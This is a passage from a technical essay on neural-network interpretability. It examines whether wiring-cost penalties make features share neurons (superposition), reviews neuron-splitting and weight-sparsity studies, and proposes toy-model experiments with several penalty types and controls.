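For clauses with four inputs and a two-way split, this is 1/128.

In the formula, doubling the number of neurons doubles the number of possible collisions, while halving each neuron's inputs divides that number by 256. The whole reduction in this model therefore comes from having fewer connections per neuron. The extra neurons make it more likely that at least one neuron still receives all the inputs of any given clause.

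We can use the same approximation to compare splitting with the two kinds of loss that a wiring cost causes. The last two networks in the table each have half as many incoming connections as the original.

| Network | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Neurons that receive a given clause | Neurons that receive two given clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | All | 8 | 8 |
| Each neuron split in two | 16 | Half | 1 | 0.06 |
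| Half the connections removed | 8 | Half | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Half the neurons removed | 4 | All | 4 | 4 |

Removing connections at random almost eliminates collisions, but it leaves many clauses without a neuron that could detect them. Removing neurons instead leaves each clause with a neuron that could detect it, but every remaining neuron can still mix every clause. A network with four neurons can't represent all eight clauses without some overlap. These figures measure only opportunities for sharing, since a neuron that receives two clauses might ignore one of them.

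A wiring-cost penalty removes connections selectively, so it could keep a clause's four inputs together and remove the rest. On the logic task, that would lead to the 40-connection solution without any extra neurons. Kong and colleagues' training included an L1 penalty on the incoming weights, but its strength of 10⁻⁷ was probably too weak to test this possibility. The weakest penalty Liu, Gan and Tegmark used in their formula-fitting experiments was 10,000 times stronger.

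### Images and overlapping inputs

Kong and colleagues repeated the splitting experiment on images. In one version, the pretrained model CLIP converted each photo into a list of numbers, and a small network used those numbers to assign the photo to one of 100 categories from the CIFAR-100 dataset. They also tested a control in which they chose each sub-neuron's inputs independently, so that sub-neurons made from the same neuron could have inputs in common. The control had as many neurons and connections as the ordinary split network. The table gives the accuracies.

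| Neurons before splitting | Original | Split, separate inputs | Split, overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

For the smallest networks, having more neurons seems to account for most of the gain. With eight original neurons, the network with overlapping inputs kept seven of the eight percentage points gained. With 32 or more original neurons, it did worse than the original network, while the network with separate inputs still did slightly better. So the number of neurons can't be the only cause.

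Kong and colleagues attribute the difference to collisions, but the control also discards trained connections. If each of two copies gets a random half of a neuron's inputs, about a quarter of the inputs reach neither copy and another quarter reach both. The lost connections could explain some or all of the one-point gap.

Other image tasks showed a similar pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, random splitting raised accuracy from 63.5% to 79.8% with three original neurons, but only from 85.2% to 86.1% with ten. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a five-layer network gained at most 1.3 points. Kong and colleagues also tried to use the trained weights to infer which inputs belonged together, but this worked no better than random splitting on the CLIP inputs or Fashion-MNIST. They suggest that their method didn't recover the true features.

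The gains depend on how much the network has to represent as well as on its size. With 25 original neurons, random splitting added 0.15 points of accuracy when there were 40 categories and 0.93 points when there were 100. More categories probably require more features, though nobody counted the features. Superposition could therefore explain the gains, but the accuracies don't show how many features shared a neuron before or after splitting.

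Choosing better connections also helped. In another CIFAR-100 experiment, Kong and colleagues periodically replaced the weakest connections with random new ones, which improved on ordinary random splitting by 4.5% with four original neurons and by 0.5% with 16. A wiring cost also selects connections during training, so it might perform better than a random split with the same number of neurons and connections.

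### Running the result in reverse

If dividing a fixed number of connections among more neurons reduces interference, dividing them among fewer should increase it. This is the most direct argument that a wiring cost could increase superposition by removing neurons. But Kong and colleagues didn't merge neurons, and a wiring cost doesn't hold the number of connections fixed.

Suppose a layer has 400 neurons with 100 incoming connections each, or 40,000 in total. Moving all 40,000 connections onto 100 neurons would give each neuron 400 inputs, which is the reverse of splitting each neuron into four. A wiring-cost penalty might instead leave 100 neurons with ten connections each, or 1,000 in total. Both layers would have 100 neurons, but those in the second would have far fewer opportunities to mix features.

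Liu, Gan and Tegmark's two-moons network is an example of the second case, since each neuron connected directly to the inputs received only one coordinate. It shows that a wiring cost can remove neurons and simplify the inputs of those that remain, but it doesn't rule out sharing in later layers or in larger networks.

A wiring cost can also remove duplicate neurons without making any features share a neuron. Kong and colleagues split every neuron regardless of its role, so reversing their procedure could force unrelated functions into the same neuron. The inference that removing neurons increases sharing is therefore strongest when few neurons are redundant and the surviving neurons keep many inputs.

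### Removing connections from language models

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, varying the number of connections and the width of the network separately. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To see how the models worked, the researchers wrote 20 simple prediction tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still perform it. They fixed every node (a neuron or an internal channel) outside the circuit at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss.

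Comparing models with equal loss makes it less likely that the circuits were smaller just because the sparse model had lost many useful features. But a small circuit shows only that a task uses few nodes and connections. Those nodes may also do other work, so circuit size doesn't measure superposition. In the quotation-mark task, four important components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used only nine of them.

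When Gao and colleagues kept the width fixed and allowed fewer nonzero weights, circuits became smaller but the models predicted less accurately. This suggests that removing connections can simplify a network even without adding neurons, although the drop in accuracy could mean that the network lost features. When they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the network wider, circuits became smaller and predictions became more accurate, which is consistent with Kong and colleagues' experiments.

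Neither comparison holds the number of active neurons fixed. Gao and colleagues report that their training method produced many dead neurons, which contribute nothing. To prevent this, they kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel. They found that this minimum made predictions worse and had an unclear effect on how understandable the network was. They also suspect that it kept some irrelevant neurons alive and made randomly chosen nodes look less likely to have a single meaning. A wiring cost has no such minimum, so it could remove those neurons.

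### Nodes with more than one meaning

Some, but not all, nodes in the sparse models had a single meaning across all the training text. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful even when connections are scarce, or that the networks may have been too narrow, with thousands of dimensions rather than millions.

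If features share neurons because neurons are scarce, widening the network at a fixed number of connections should eventually give each feature its own neuron. If they share because superposition is useful in itself, some sharing should remain however wide the network gets. The improvement with width favors scarcity but doesn't rule out the other explanation.

The quotation-mark circuit also shows why a node with more than one meaning may not involve superposition. One node is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. If the responses have equal strength, single and double marks correspond to directions at right angles, as in the earlier example where rotation caused polysemanticity. This arrangement requires more incoming connections than giving each kind of mark its own node, but it lets a later part of the network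 use the first node to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Simplifying a circuit by hand can also hide superposition. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, two layers wrote similar signals to the same channel. Gao and colleagues removed one signal and strengthened the other, but recognized that this could conceal a second feature. To check, they replaced one layer's signal with a linear function of the other's. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the signal, so the signal was mostly but not completely redundant. The same check would also be useful to anyone who combines similar neurons in a wiring diagram.

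Another reason for caution in applying these results to wiring costs is that Gao and colleagues also limited activity directly, keeping only about the largest quarter of values at each location. This limit also encourages dedicated neurons, since inactive neurons don't count towards it. They found that activity became more concentrated as weights became sparser, and that moderate limits on activity improved the results further. The limit is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but it makes the effect of the missing connections harder to isolate.

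Their limit on weights also counts every connection equally, whatever its length or strength. Using five neurons for a feature instead of one takes five times as many connections but raises a wiring-cost penalty only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A limit on the number of connections should therefore discourage spreading a feature across neurons more strongly than a wiring-cost penalty does. Because the limit ignores length, the experiments can't show whether penalizing long connections would make features share nearby neurons.

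### The meaning of a single connection

Examining individual weights is another way to test whether sparse networks separate their features. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the current word is `import` or `from`".

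To test a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim restored the weight only where the rule applied. They accepted the rule only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text, and repeated the test on ten samples the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
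|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%, because the table uses the paper's strictest test. The two models trained on stories give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture. The share of weights with a reliable rule was more than six times as large in the sparse model, which had most of its connections removed, as in the other.

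A neuron can have several meanings even when each of its input connections has only one. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responded mainly to numbers and had nine nonzero input weights. The rules for those weights included separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. If later layers use only the presence of a number, combining these inputs is merging. If they also use the number's length, they would have to recover it from elsewhere or from the strength of the neuron's response.

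These features may also share a neuron because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* calls this structural interference. For example, the days of the week may share a group of dimensions because a model has to represent their order. Giving each related feature its own neuron could remove this useful structure. Counting features per neuron doesn't distinguish this case from sharing between unrelated features.

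The weight tests are also limited because their rules mostly describe the current word and its immediate neighbours, so they can miss weights that respond to an idea spread over a sentence. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. The low percentages therefore don't mean that all the other weights mix unrelated features, and the higher percentages in sparse models don't show that every neuron represents only one feature.

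### The fewest connections that keep every feature

A network that keeps losing connections eventually can't compute everything it did before. Adler and Shavit derive the lower limits mentioned earlier by counting how many different functions a network might have to compute. If the same architecture must be able to compute any of N functions with only its parameters changing, the parameters need at least N different settings. Recording which setting the network uses takes at least log₂ N bits.

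In their task of detecting pairs of features, a network with m inputs and m outputs has about m²/2 possible pairs for each output, which gives roughly

minimum bits = m log₂(m²/2)

For a million outputs, this is about 39 million bits. Adler and Shavit also consider networks that give wrong answers on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is less than half. For this problem, the minimum still grows at least in proportion to m log m.

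The minimum number of neurons, √(m log m) up to constant factors, follows if we also assume that the network has a fixed number of square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, so that n neurons provide storage proportional to n². Reaching that minimum requires using most of the possible connections, so if a wiring-cost penalty sets most weights to zero, the network needs more neurons to compute the same functions.

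For example, suppose that a weight matrix joins two layers of 5,000 neurons each, and that each nonzero weight has eight bits of precision. Storing 39 million bits takes just over three million nonzero weights, or about 13% of the 25 million possible connections. With 50,000 neurons per layer, it takes about two million, because the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information and there are more positions to choose from. Gao and colleagues give the same reason why a wider network can express more with the same number of nonzero weights.

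Using ten times as many neurons therefore reduces the minimum number of connections by only about a third. Below that minimum, no arrangement of features can preserve every function, whether the network uses dedicated neurons or superposition. A wiring cost that removes both neurons and connections must eventually make the network drop functions or make more errors. The minimum is only a lower limit, so a network could start to lose functions during training while it still has many more connections than that.

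This limit applies to most functions in a large family, so a particular task with a regular pattern might need far fewer connections. The limit also counts only bits, so a network could reduce its wiring cost for a while by shortening or weakening connections without removing any.

The limit also applies to computing functions, which requires far more neurons than storing features does. Adler and Shavit note that the number of neurons needed to store m features can grow as slowly as log m if only a few features are active at once. Under a wiring cost, a layer that only passes on features could therefore end up much narrower than one that has to combine them.

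## Toy-model experiments that could settle the question

No one appears to have trained networks with a wiring cost and then measured superposition in them. In the closest published experiment, *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained image classifiers with a different spatial penalty, on the squared differences between the weights of neighbouring neurons. They fitted sparse autoencoders to a middle layer to find candidate features. At the strongest penalty setting, the average number of candidate features active at once fell by 11%, and the share that were almost never active rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. Individual neurons were no more selective for particular image categories than without the penalty.

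Fewer active candidates could mean less superposition, but accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 59.6%. Across the nine networks, differences in accuracy accounted for 72% of the variance in the number of active candidates. The counts are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes autoencoders with a limit of 32 active candidates but reports averages above 1,100. Two neighbouring neurons with identical weights incur no penalty, however large those weights are, so the penalty does not push the network to lose neurons.

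A direct test needs features that the experimenter can count and a penalty that can remove neurons. The figures in the test proposed below are calculations unless they come from a named study.

### The absolute-value network

Elhage and colleagues designed a network that makes a good starting point. It has 100 inputs, each of which counts as a feature, and has to output the absolute value of every one. Each input is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The signal passes through 40 ReLU neurons:

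h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Errors on feature i count in proportion to 0.8ⁱ, so each feature matters 20% less than the one before it.

A single ReLU neuron can't compute an absolute value, because it responds to only one sign. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x), and the output adds them together. It is simplest to count these as two half-features. Features have to share neurons when there is more than one half-feature per neuron, so the 40 neurons have room for 40 of the 200 half-features without sharing.

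Elhage and colleagues found that every neuron represented a single feature when features were present at least 30% of the time. At 10%, a few neurons also responded slightly to other features. At 3%, a small number of neurons each represented many unimportant features. That group grew as the features became rarer, and at 0.1% it included every neuron.

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes how two features could share a neuron. For example, the first feature might have an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of ½, while the second has −½ and 2. Both reach their own outputs at full strength. The first feature leaks into the second's output at four times full strength, but the second leaks into the first's at only a quarter. Another neuron suppresses the second output whenever the large leak would occur.

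The absolute weights on the shared neuron add up to 5, compared with 4 for two dedicated neurons, and the suppressing neuron needs connections too, so a wiring cost should discourage this arrangement. More generally, every feature here has its own input and output, so the earlier limit on wiring applies. If all connections have the same length, no encoding has a lower wiring cost than using a dedicated neuron for each half-feature.

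The experiment should also include a version with 200 hidden neurons, enough to compute all 100 absolute values without error. This would separate the effect of scarce neurons from the effect of the penalty. If all connections are equally long, superposition can't reduce this network's prediction loss or wiring cost, so any superposition that appears must be an accident of training.

### Adjustments before adding a penalty

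The importance curve is too steep for this purpose. The 20 most important features carry 98.8% of the total importance, so representing the other 80 in superposition could barely reduce the loss. With importances of 0.98ⁱ, the top 20 would carry only 38%, and the last feature would be about a seventh as important as the first. Running both versions would be best, because the original curve allows comparison with Elhage and colleagues' results.

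Importance also determines which penalty strengths are useful. Each half-feature contributes Ip/6 to the loss, where I is the feature's importance and p is the probability that it is present. By the dropping threshold derived earlier, with lengths of 1, two dedicated neurons are worth their wiring only if

Ip > 11λ

approximately. For features present 10% of the time and the original importance curve, about ten features pass this test at λ = 0.001, about 20 at 0.0001 and about 30 at 0.00001. At any λ above 0.0001, a 40-neuron network would therefore have enough neurons for every feature worth keeping. With the flatter curve, all 100 features pass at any λ below about 0.0012, which leaves a wide range in which the penalty is active but doesn't by itself make features worthless.

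The same formula shows that λ has to shrink in proportion to p. If an experimenter made features ten times rarer and kept λ the same, the network would drop more of them, and this could look like an effect of sparsity on superposition.

Experimenters should run a pilot study to choose the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained their 50-neuron network with several losses. With squared error, it learned half of its 100 features perfectly and ignored the rest. When they raised the error to any power from 2.5 to 8, it learned all 100 about equally well. Elhage and colleagues' networks did share neurons under squared error, so the outcome seems to depend on details such as unequal feature importance or the function the network computes. Before adding a wiring cost, experimenters should check that an unpenalized 40-neuron network represents more than 40 half-features. If it doesn't, they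 could switch to the fourth power of the error.

### Five penalties

The experiment would compare five conditions.

| Condition | What adds to the penalty | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Nothing | Superposition from the task alone |
| Plain L1 | Absolute weight | The effect of sparse weights |
| Distance-weighted L1 | Absolute weight times length | The effect of locality |
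| Shuffled lengths | Absolute weight times the length of a randomly chosen connection | The effect of unequal lengths without geometry |
| Charge per neuron | The combined size of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights | The effect of having fewer neurons |

The inputs and outputs sit in two matching rows, with the hidden neurons in a row between them. The inputs and outputs have to stay in fixed positions, because the swapping that Liu, Gan and Tegmark normally allow during training could undo the layout under test. Biases should be exempt from the penalty, which would otherwise discourage any form of superposition that needs them.

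Dividing each length by the average, as Mészáros and colleagues did, would bring the distance-weighted penalty closer to plain L1. But a trained network mostly keeps short connections. With the dimensions that Liu, Gan and Tegmark used for formulas, the shortest connections are only 13% of the average length. At the same λ, the penalty on a path straight through the network would be about an eighth of what it is under plain L1. A fair comparison should therefore test each penalty over a range of λ.

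For the shuffled condition, the experimenter assigns the same set of lengths to the connections at random, separately for incoming and outgoing connections. The network still has short and long connections, but a neuron with a short connection to one feature no longer tends to have short connections to neighbouring features. If distance-weighted and shuffled networks show the same superposition, locality isn't responsible for it. The two conditions aren't perfectly matched, because few neurons in the shuffled network would have both a short incoming and a short outgoing connection for the same feature. With 200 hidden neurons, a typical feature's two shortest paths would be roughly 50% longer than in the spatial network.

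Shuffling the positions of the hidden neurons wouldn't work as a control, though it would be simpler. All hidden neurons start with weights from the same random distribution, so if neurons 7 and 30 trade places before training, each takes over the other's role, and the trained networks are the same on average apart from the numbering. Shuffling the positions after training would lengthen the wiring but wouldn't change which neurons represent each feature.

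A common way to penalize each active neuron is to take the square root of the sum of its squared weights, then add up the results over all neurons. Simply counting neurons wouldn't work, because a count changes in jumps and gradient descent needs a smooth slope. If two half-features each have their own neuron, with one incoming and one outgoing weight of 1, the total penalty is 2√2, or 2.83. If they share one neuron with two incoming and two outgoing weights of 1, it is 2. Plain L1 gives 4 in both cases, so only the per-neuron penalty favors sharing. If even this penalty never increased superposition, the task would probably be too insensitive to test the other penalties.

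### Spacing and placement

A distance penalty should favor superposition under crowding, when few free neurons are nearby. The experimenter could vary crowding by placing 40 of the 200 hidden neurons between the inputs and outputs and moving the other 160 progressively further to one side. Free neurons are nearby when the 160 are not displaced, but when they are very far away, the network behaves almost as if it had only 40 neurons.

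If crowding matters, superposition should increase somewhere between these extremes. In the three-feature example, the crossover came at about three times the normal distance, but the absolute-value network uses different codes, so its figure could differ. Moving the neurons should change nothing under plain L1, which gives a check on the software.

Placement matters too, because distance affects which features can share a neuron with a small distance penalty, while the data determine which can share one without errors. Suppose the 100 features form 20 groups of five. In one dataset, the members of a group usually occur together, and in another they never do. The experimenter places each group side by side in half of the networks and scatters its members in the other half. A distance penalty should produce the most superposition when neighbouring features never occur together, because they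 can then share a nearby neuron with little interference, and the least when neighbours usually occur together.

### Whether losing neurons is the cause

If a wiring-cost penalty leaves a 200-neuron network with 60 active neurons and more half-features on each, the loss of neurons may not have caused the sharing, because the penalty also changed the connections.

One test is to train a second set of networks with the same penalty but prevent their neurons from dropping out. For each neuron, the experimenter multiplies the total wiring cost of the incoming connections by that of the outgoing ones and keeps the product above a minimum. The product works better than either total alone because rescaling doesn't change it. Some of these neurons might stay active without doing anything useful, as Gao and colleagues suspected of theirs, so the experimenter must also check that removing each one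 increases the error. If superposition rises only in the networks that can lose neurons, the loss of neurons is the likely cause.

The other comparison is with unpenalized networks that have 60 hidden neurons from the start. For example, the unpenalized 200-neuron networks might have 1.0 half-features per active neuron and the penalized ones 1.6. If unpenalized 60-neuron networks also reach 1.6, the smaller width is enough to explain the increase. If they reach 2.2, the penalty has made the networks superpose less than their width alone would suggest, even though a comparison with only the unpenalized 200-neuron networks shows an increase.

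A variation tests whether the penalty made the network drop features. The experimenter removes the penalty from the network with 60 surviving neurons, restores its missing connections with small random weights and continues training. If many more features appear, those neurons were able to represent them and the penalty was preventing it. The restored weights can't start at zero because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight on its path, so if the incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, training can't change either one.

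For the same reason, the way λ changes during training matters as well as its final value. In their formula experiments, Liu, Gan and Tegmark raised λ from 0.001 to 0.01 for the middle half of training and then lowered it again. Features that disappeared in the middle phase might have survived if λ had stayed at 0.001. The proposed experiment should keep λ constant in some runs and raise it slowly from zero in others.

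All of these comparisons should match networks on prediction loss, excluding the wiring penalty, and separately on the number of represented features. Matching on loss alone isn't enough with the original importance curve, because a network could stop representing dozens of unimportant features with hardly any change in loss. Elhage and colleagues also point out that losses at different sparsities aren't comparable, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

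### Counting features and neurons

Counting features from weights is risky in these networks. Elhage and colleagues add up squared weights, and Liu, Liu and Gore count a feature if its weight vector is longer than ½. In the earlier example of a path with one short and one long connection, rescaling gave weights of about 4.6 and 0.22. Summing the squared weights gives 21 for this one half-feature if the short connection comes first, and 0.05 if the long one does.

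It is safer to judge a feature by the network's output. Shi and colleagues score recovery as

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the feature)

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a constant guess. Here, the experimenter would compare the output with the target for each sign of the input separately. This score tolerates moderate shrinkage. By the earlier calculation, a feature with its own neurons keeps at least two thirds of its strength until dropping it becomes the better choice, and at two thirds, R² is still about 0.89. Scores well between 0 and 0.89 are therefore more likely to come from interference than from shrinkage, and the experimenter should report counts for several cutoffs in that range. Another precaution is to hold the zero weights at zero after training and briefly retrain the others without the penalty.

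To count active neurons over a range of cutoffs, the experimenter can rank them by the same product of incoming and outgoing costs, remove them one by one and plot the number remaining against the error. Average error hides neurons that serve rare features, because losing a feature that is present in one of every 1,000 inputs barely affects the average. The test should therefore include a separate set of inputs for each feature in which that feature is always present.

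To find how many neurons a half-feature uses, let aₖ be the gain from its input to its own output through neuron k. The effective number of neurons is

(Σ|aₖ|)² / Σaₖ²

This measure equals 1 for a single neuron, 5 for five equally strong neurons, and about 1.2 for two neurons when one is ten times as strong as the other. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could count incoming weights above 0.05 because their network had a clear gap between large and small weights. A network with a wiring cost may not have such a gap.

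Capacity needs two corrections. The experimenter has to put the neurons on a common scale, for example by making each neuron's largest incoming weight 1, as Elhage and colleagues did for their plots, and then rescale every half-feature's weight vector to length 1. In the asymmetric pair above, the incoming weights have sizes 2 and ½. Without the second correction, the half-features have capacities of 0.94 and 0.06, as if the first had the neuron almost to itself, even though both reach their outputs at full strength. With it, each has a capacity of 0.5. The experimenter has to exclude half-features that the network no longer represents before rescaling the vectors, because rescaling would turn their tiny leftover weights into full-sized overlaps.

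The most direct evidence would come from errors on specially chosen inputs. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and four combinations of signs for each, so 19,800 inputs cover every pair at full strength. Each explanation leaves a different pattern:

- If the network has dropped a feature, its output hardly responds even when the feature is alone.
- If two features have merged, either one alone also activates the other's output.
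- If two features are in superposition, each is mostly correct alone, but they cause errors together.
- If each has its own neurons, adding the second doesn't affect the first.

In the standard task, merging always causes errors because every feature has its own output. To check whether the measurements detect harmless merging, the experimenter could replace the separate outputs for some pairs of features with a single output, the sum of their absolute values. One neuron could then handle one half-feature from each input without causing errors, and the decoder test described earlier should identify the pair as merged.

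### Number of networks

The experiments would test the seven feature frequencies that Elhage and colleagues used, at two widths, with nine values of λ for each of the four penalties. Including the unpenalized networks, that makes 518 settings. Training ten networks per setting would require 5,180 networks for each importance curve, not counting the tests of spacing and placement. This is feasible because the larger networks have only about 40,000 weights each.

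The experimenter should report both the average network and the one with the lowest total loss. If sharing appears in the average 200-neuron network but not in the best one, it is probably incidental, as in Lecomte and colleagues' work. If it appears in both, the penalty itself may favor sharing.

The statistical tests should treat each trained network as one observation. Ranka and colleagues tested in their main experiment whether the neurons most active for a category affected the output more than random neurons did, and whether the spatial penalty strengthened this effect. Comparing three networks with the penalty and three without gave a p-value of 0.082. The p-value fell below 0.0001 when they counted 20 categories in each network as separate observations, but categories from the same network aren't independent.

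### Predictions

The table gives each view's predictions for the absolute-value task as λ rises.

| View | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing neurons increases superposition | Half-features per active neuron rise above 1 and capacity falls. Keeping the neurons active prevents both changes. | Neurons disappear but overlap doesn't increase at equal loss, or it increases just as much when the neurons stay active. |
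| Wiring costs reduce superposition | Each surviving half-feature moves towards one neuron of its own. Overlap is lower than in unpenalized networks of the same surviving width. | At equal width and equal numbers of represented features, penalized networks have as much overlap as unpenalized ones, or more. |
| Networks drop features instead | Features disappear roughly in order of importance times frequency, or earlier if their paths are long. The ratio changes little. | Active neurons fall well below one per half-feature while all the half-features survive. |

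Different views could hold in different parts of the experiment. In the 200-neuron network with plain L1, the calculations favor dropping some features and giving the rest their own neurons. If the pilot succeeds, the 40-neuron network should start with superposition and lose it as the penalty removes the features that share neurons. The first view is most likely to hold with a distance penalty when nearby neurons are scarce. If superposition didn't increase even there, it would be hard to argue that wiring costs increase it in this task.

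A rise in superposition under the per-neuron penalty alone would support only part of the first view. It would show that penalizing neurons makes features share them, but a wiring cost doesn't penalize neurons directly.

### Richer tasks

The next experiment could use Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, because they have already worked out most of how it functions. Given the set of neurons for each feature, three numbers describe the network well: a weight for neurons in the set, a weight for neurons outside it, and an overall scale for the output. From the sets and these three numbers, they rebuilt a network whose loss was only 13% higher than the original's.

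A wiring cost could shorten the codes, which currently use five to seven neurons per feature, make the network stop representing half the features, or have little effect until performance collapses. The penalty may remove the weights outside the codes first. These weights average only −0.02, but there are about 4,450 of them, and they make up roughly a third of the total absolute weight in the first layer. Refitting the three numbers at each penalty strength λ would show whether the network still works the same way.

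Kong and colleagues' clause task would then test features that depend on several inputs at once. In such tasks, a network can reduce its wiring by merging clauses, because the output doesn't depend on which clause is true. Adding an output for each clause would prevent this, so comparing the two versions would show how much of the sharing is merging.

On images or text, experimenters have to estimate the number of features. Bereska and colleagues calculate an effective-feature count from sparse autoencoders. In toy models, this count correlated closely with the known amount of superposition (r = 0.94). It remained stable as they enlarged the autoencoder, as long as they penalized its activity strongly enough. When the penalty was too weak, the count kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into many.

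Their other experiments suggest varying network width and task difficulty. When they trained image classifiers to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the input, the number of effective features rose in wide networks on easy tasks and fell in narrow networks on hard ones. A wiring cost could also have opposite effects at different widths, so testing a single network size wouldn't be enough.

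Timing could also distort the comparison. In a network that learned addition modulo 53, the feature count dropped sharply when the network stopped memorizing examples and began to solve new ones. If a wiring-cost penalty made this drop happen earlier, networks compared after the same number of training steps could show a difference in superposition that would later disappear. Experimenters should measure features throughout training and compare networks at the same stage of learning.

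A count from autoencoders describes a layer's activity, not how the network uses it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes an independent check, which splits each weight matrix into simple parts and tests which ones the network can do without on a given input. There can be more parts than the matrix has dimensions, so the method can detect computations that share neurons. It recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models. If a wiring cost reduced the number of neurons but the method still found as many separate mechanisms, the remaining neurons would each have to serve more than one mechanism. However, some mechanisms consist of several parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues could group those parts easily only because they already knew what the mechanisms were.
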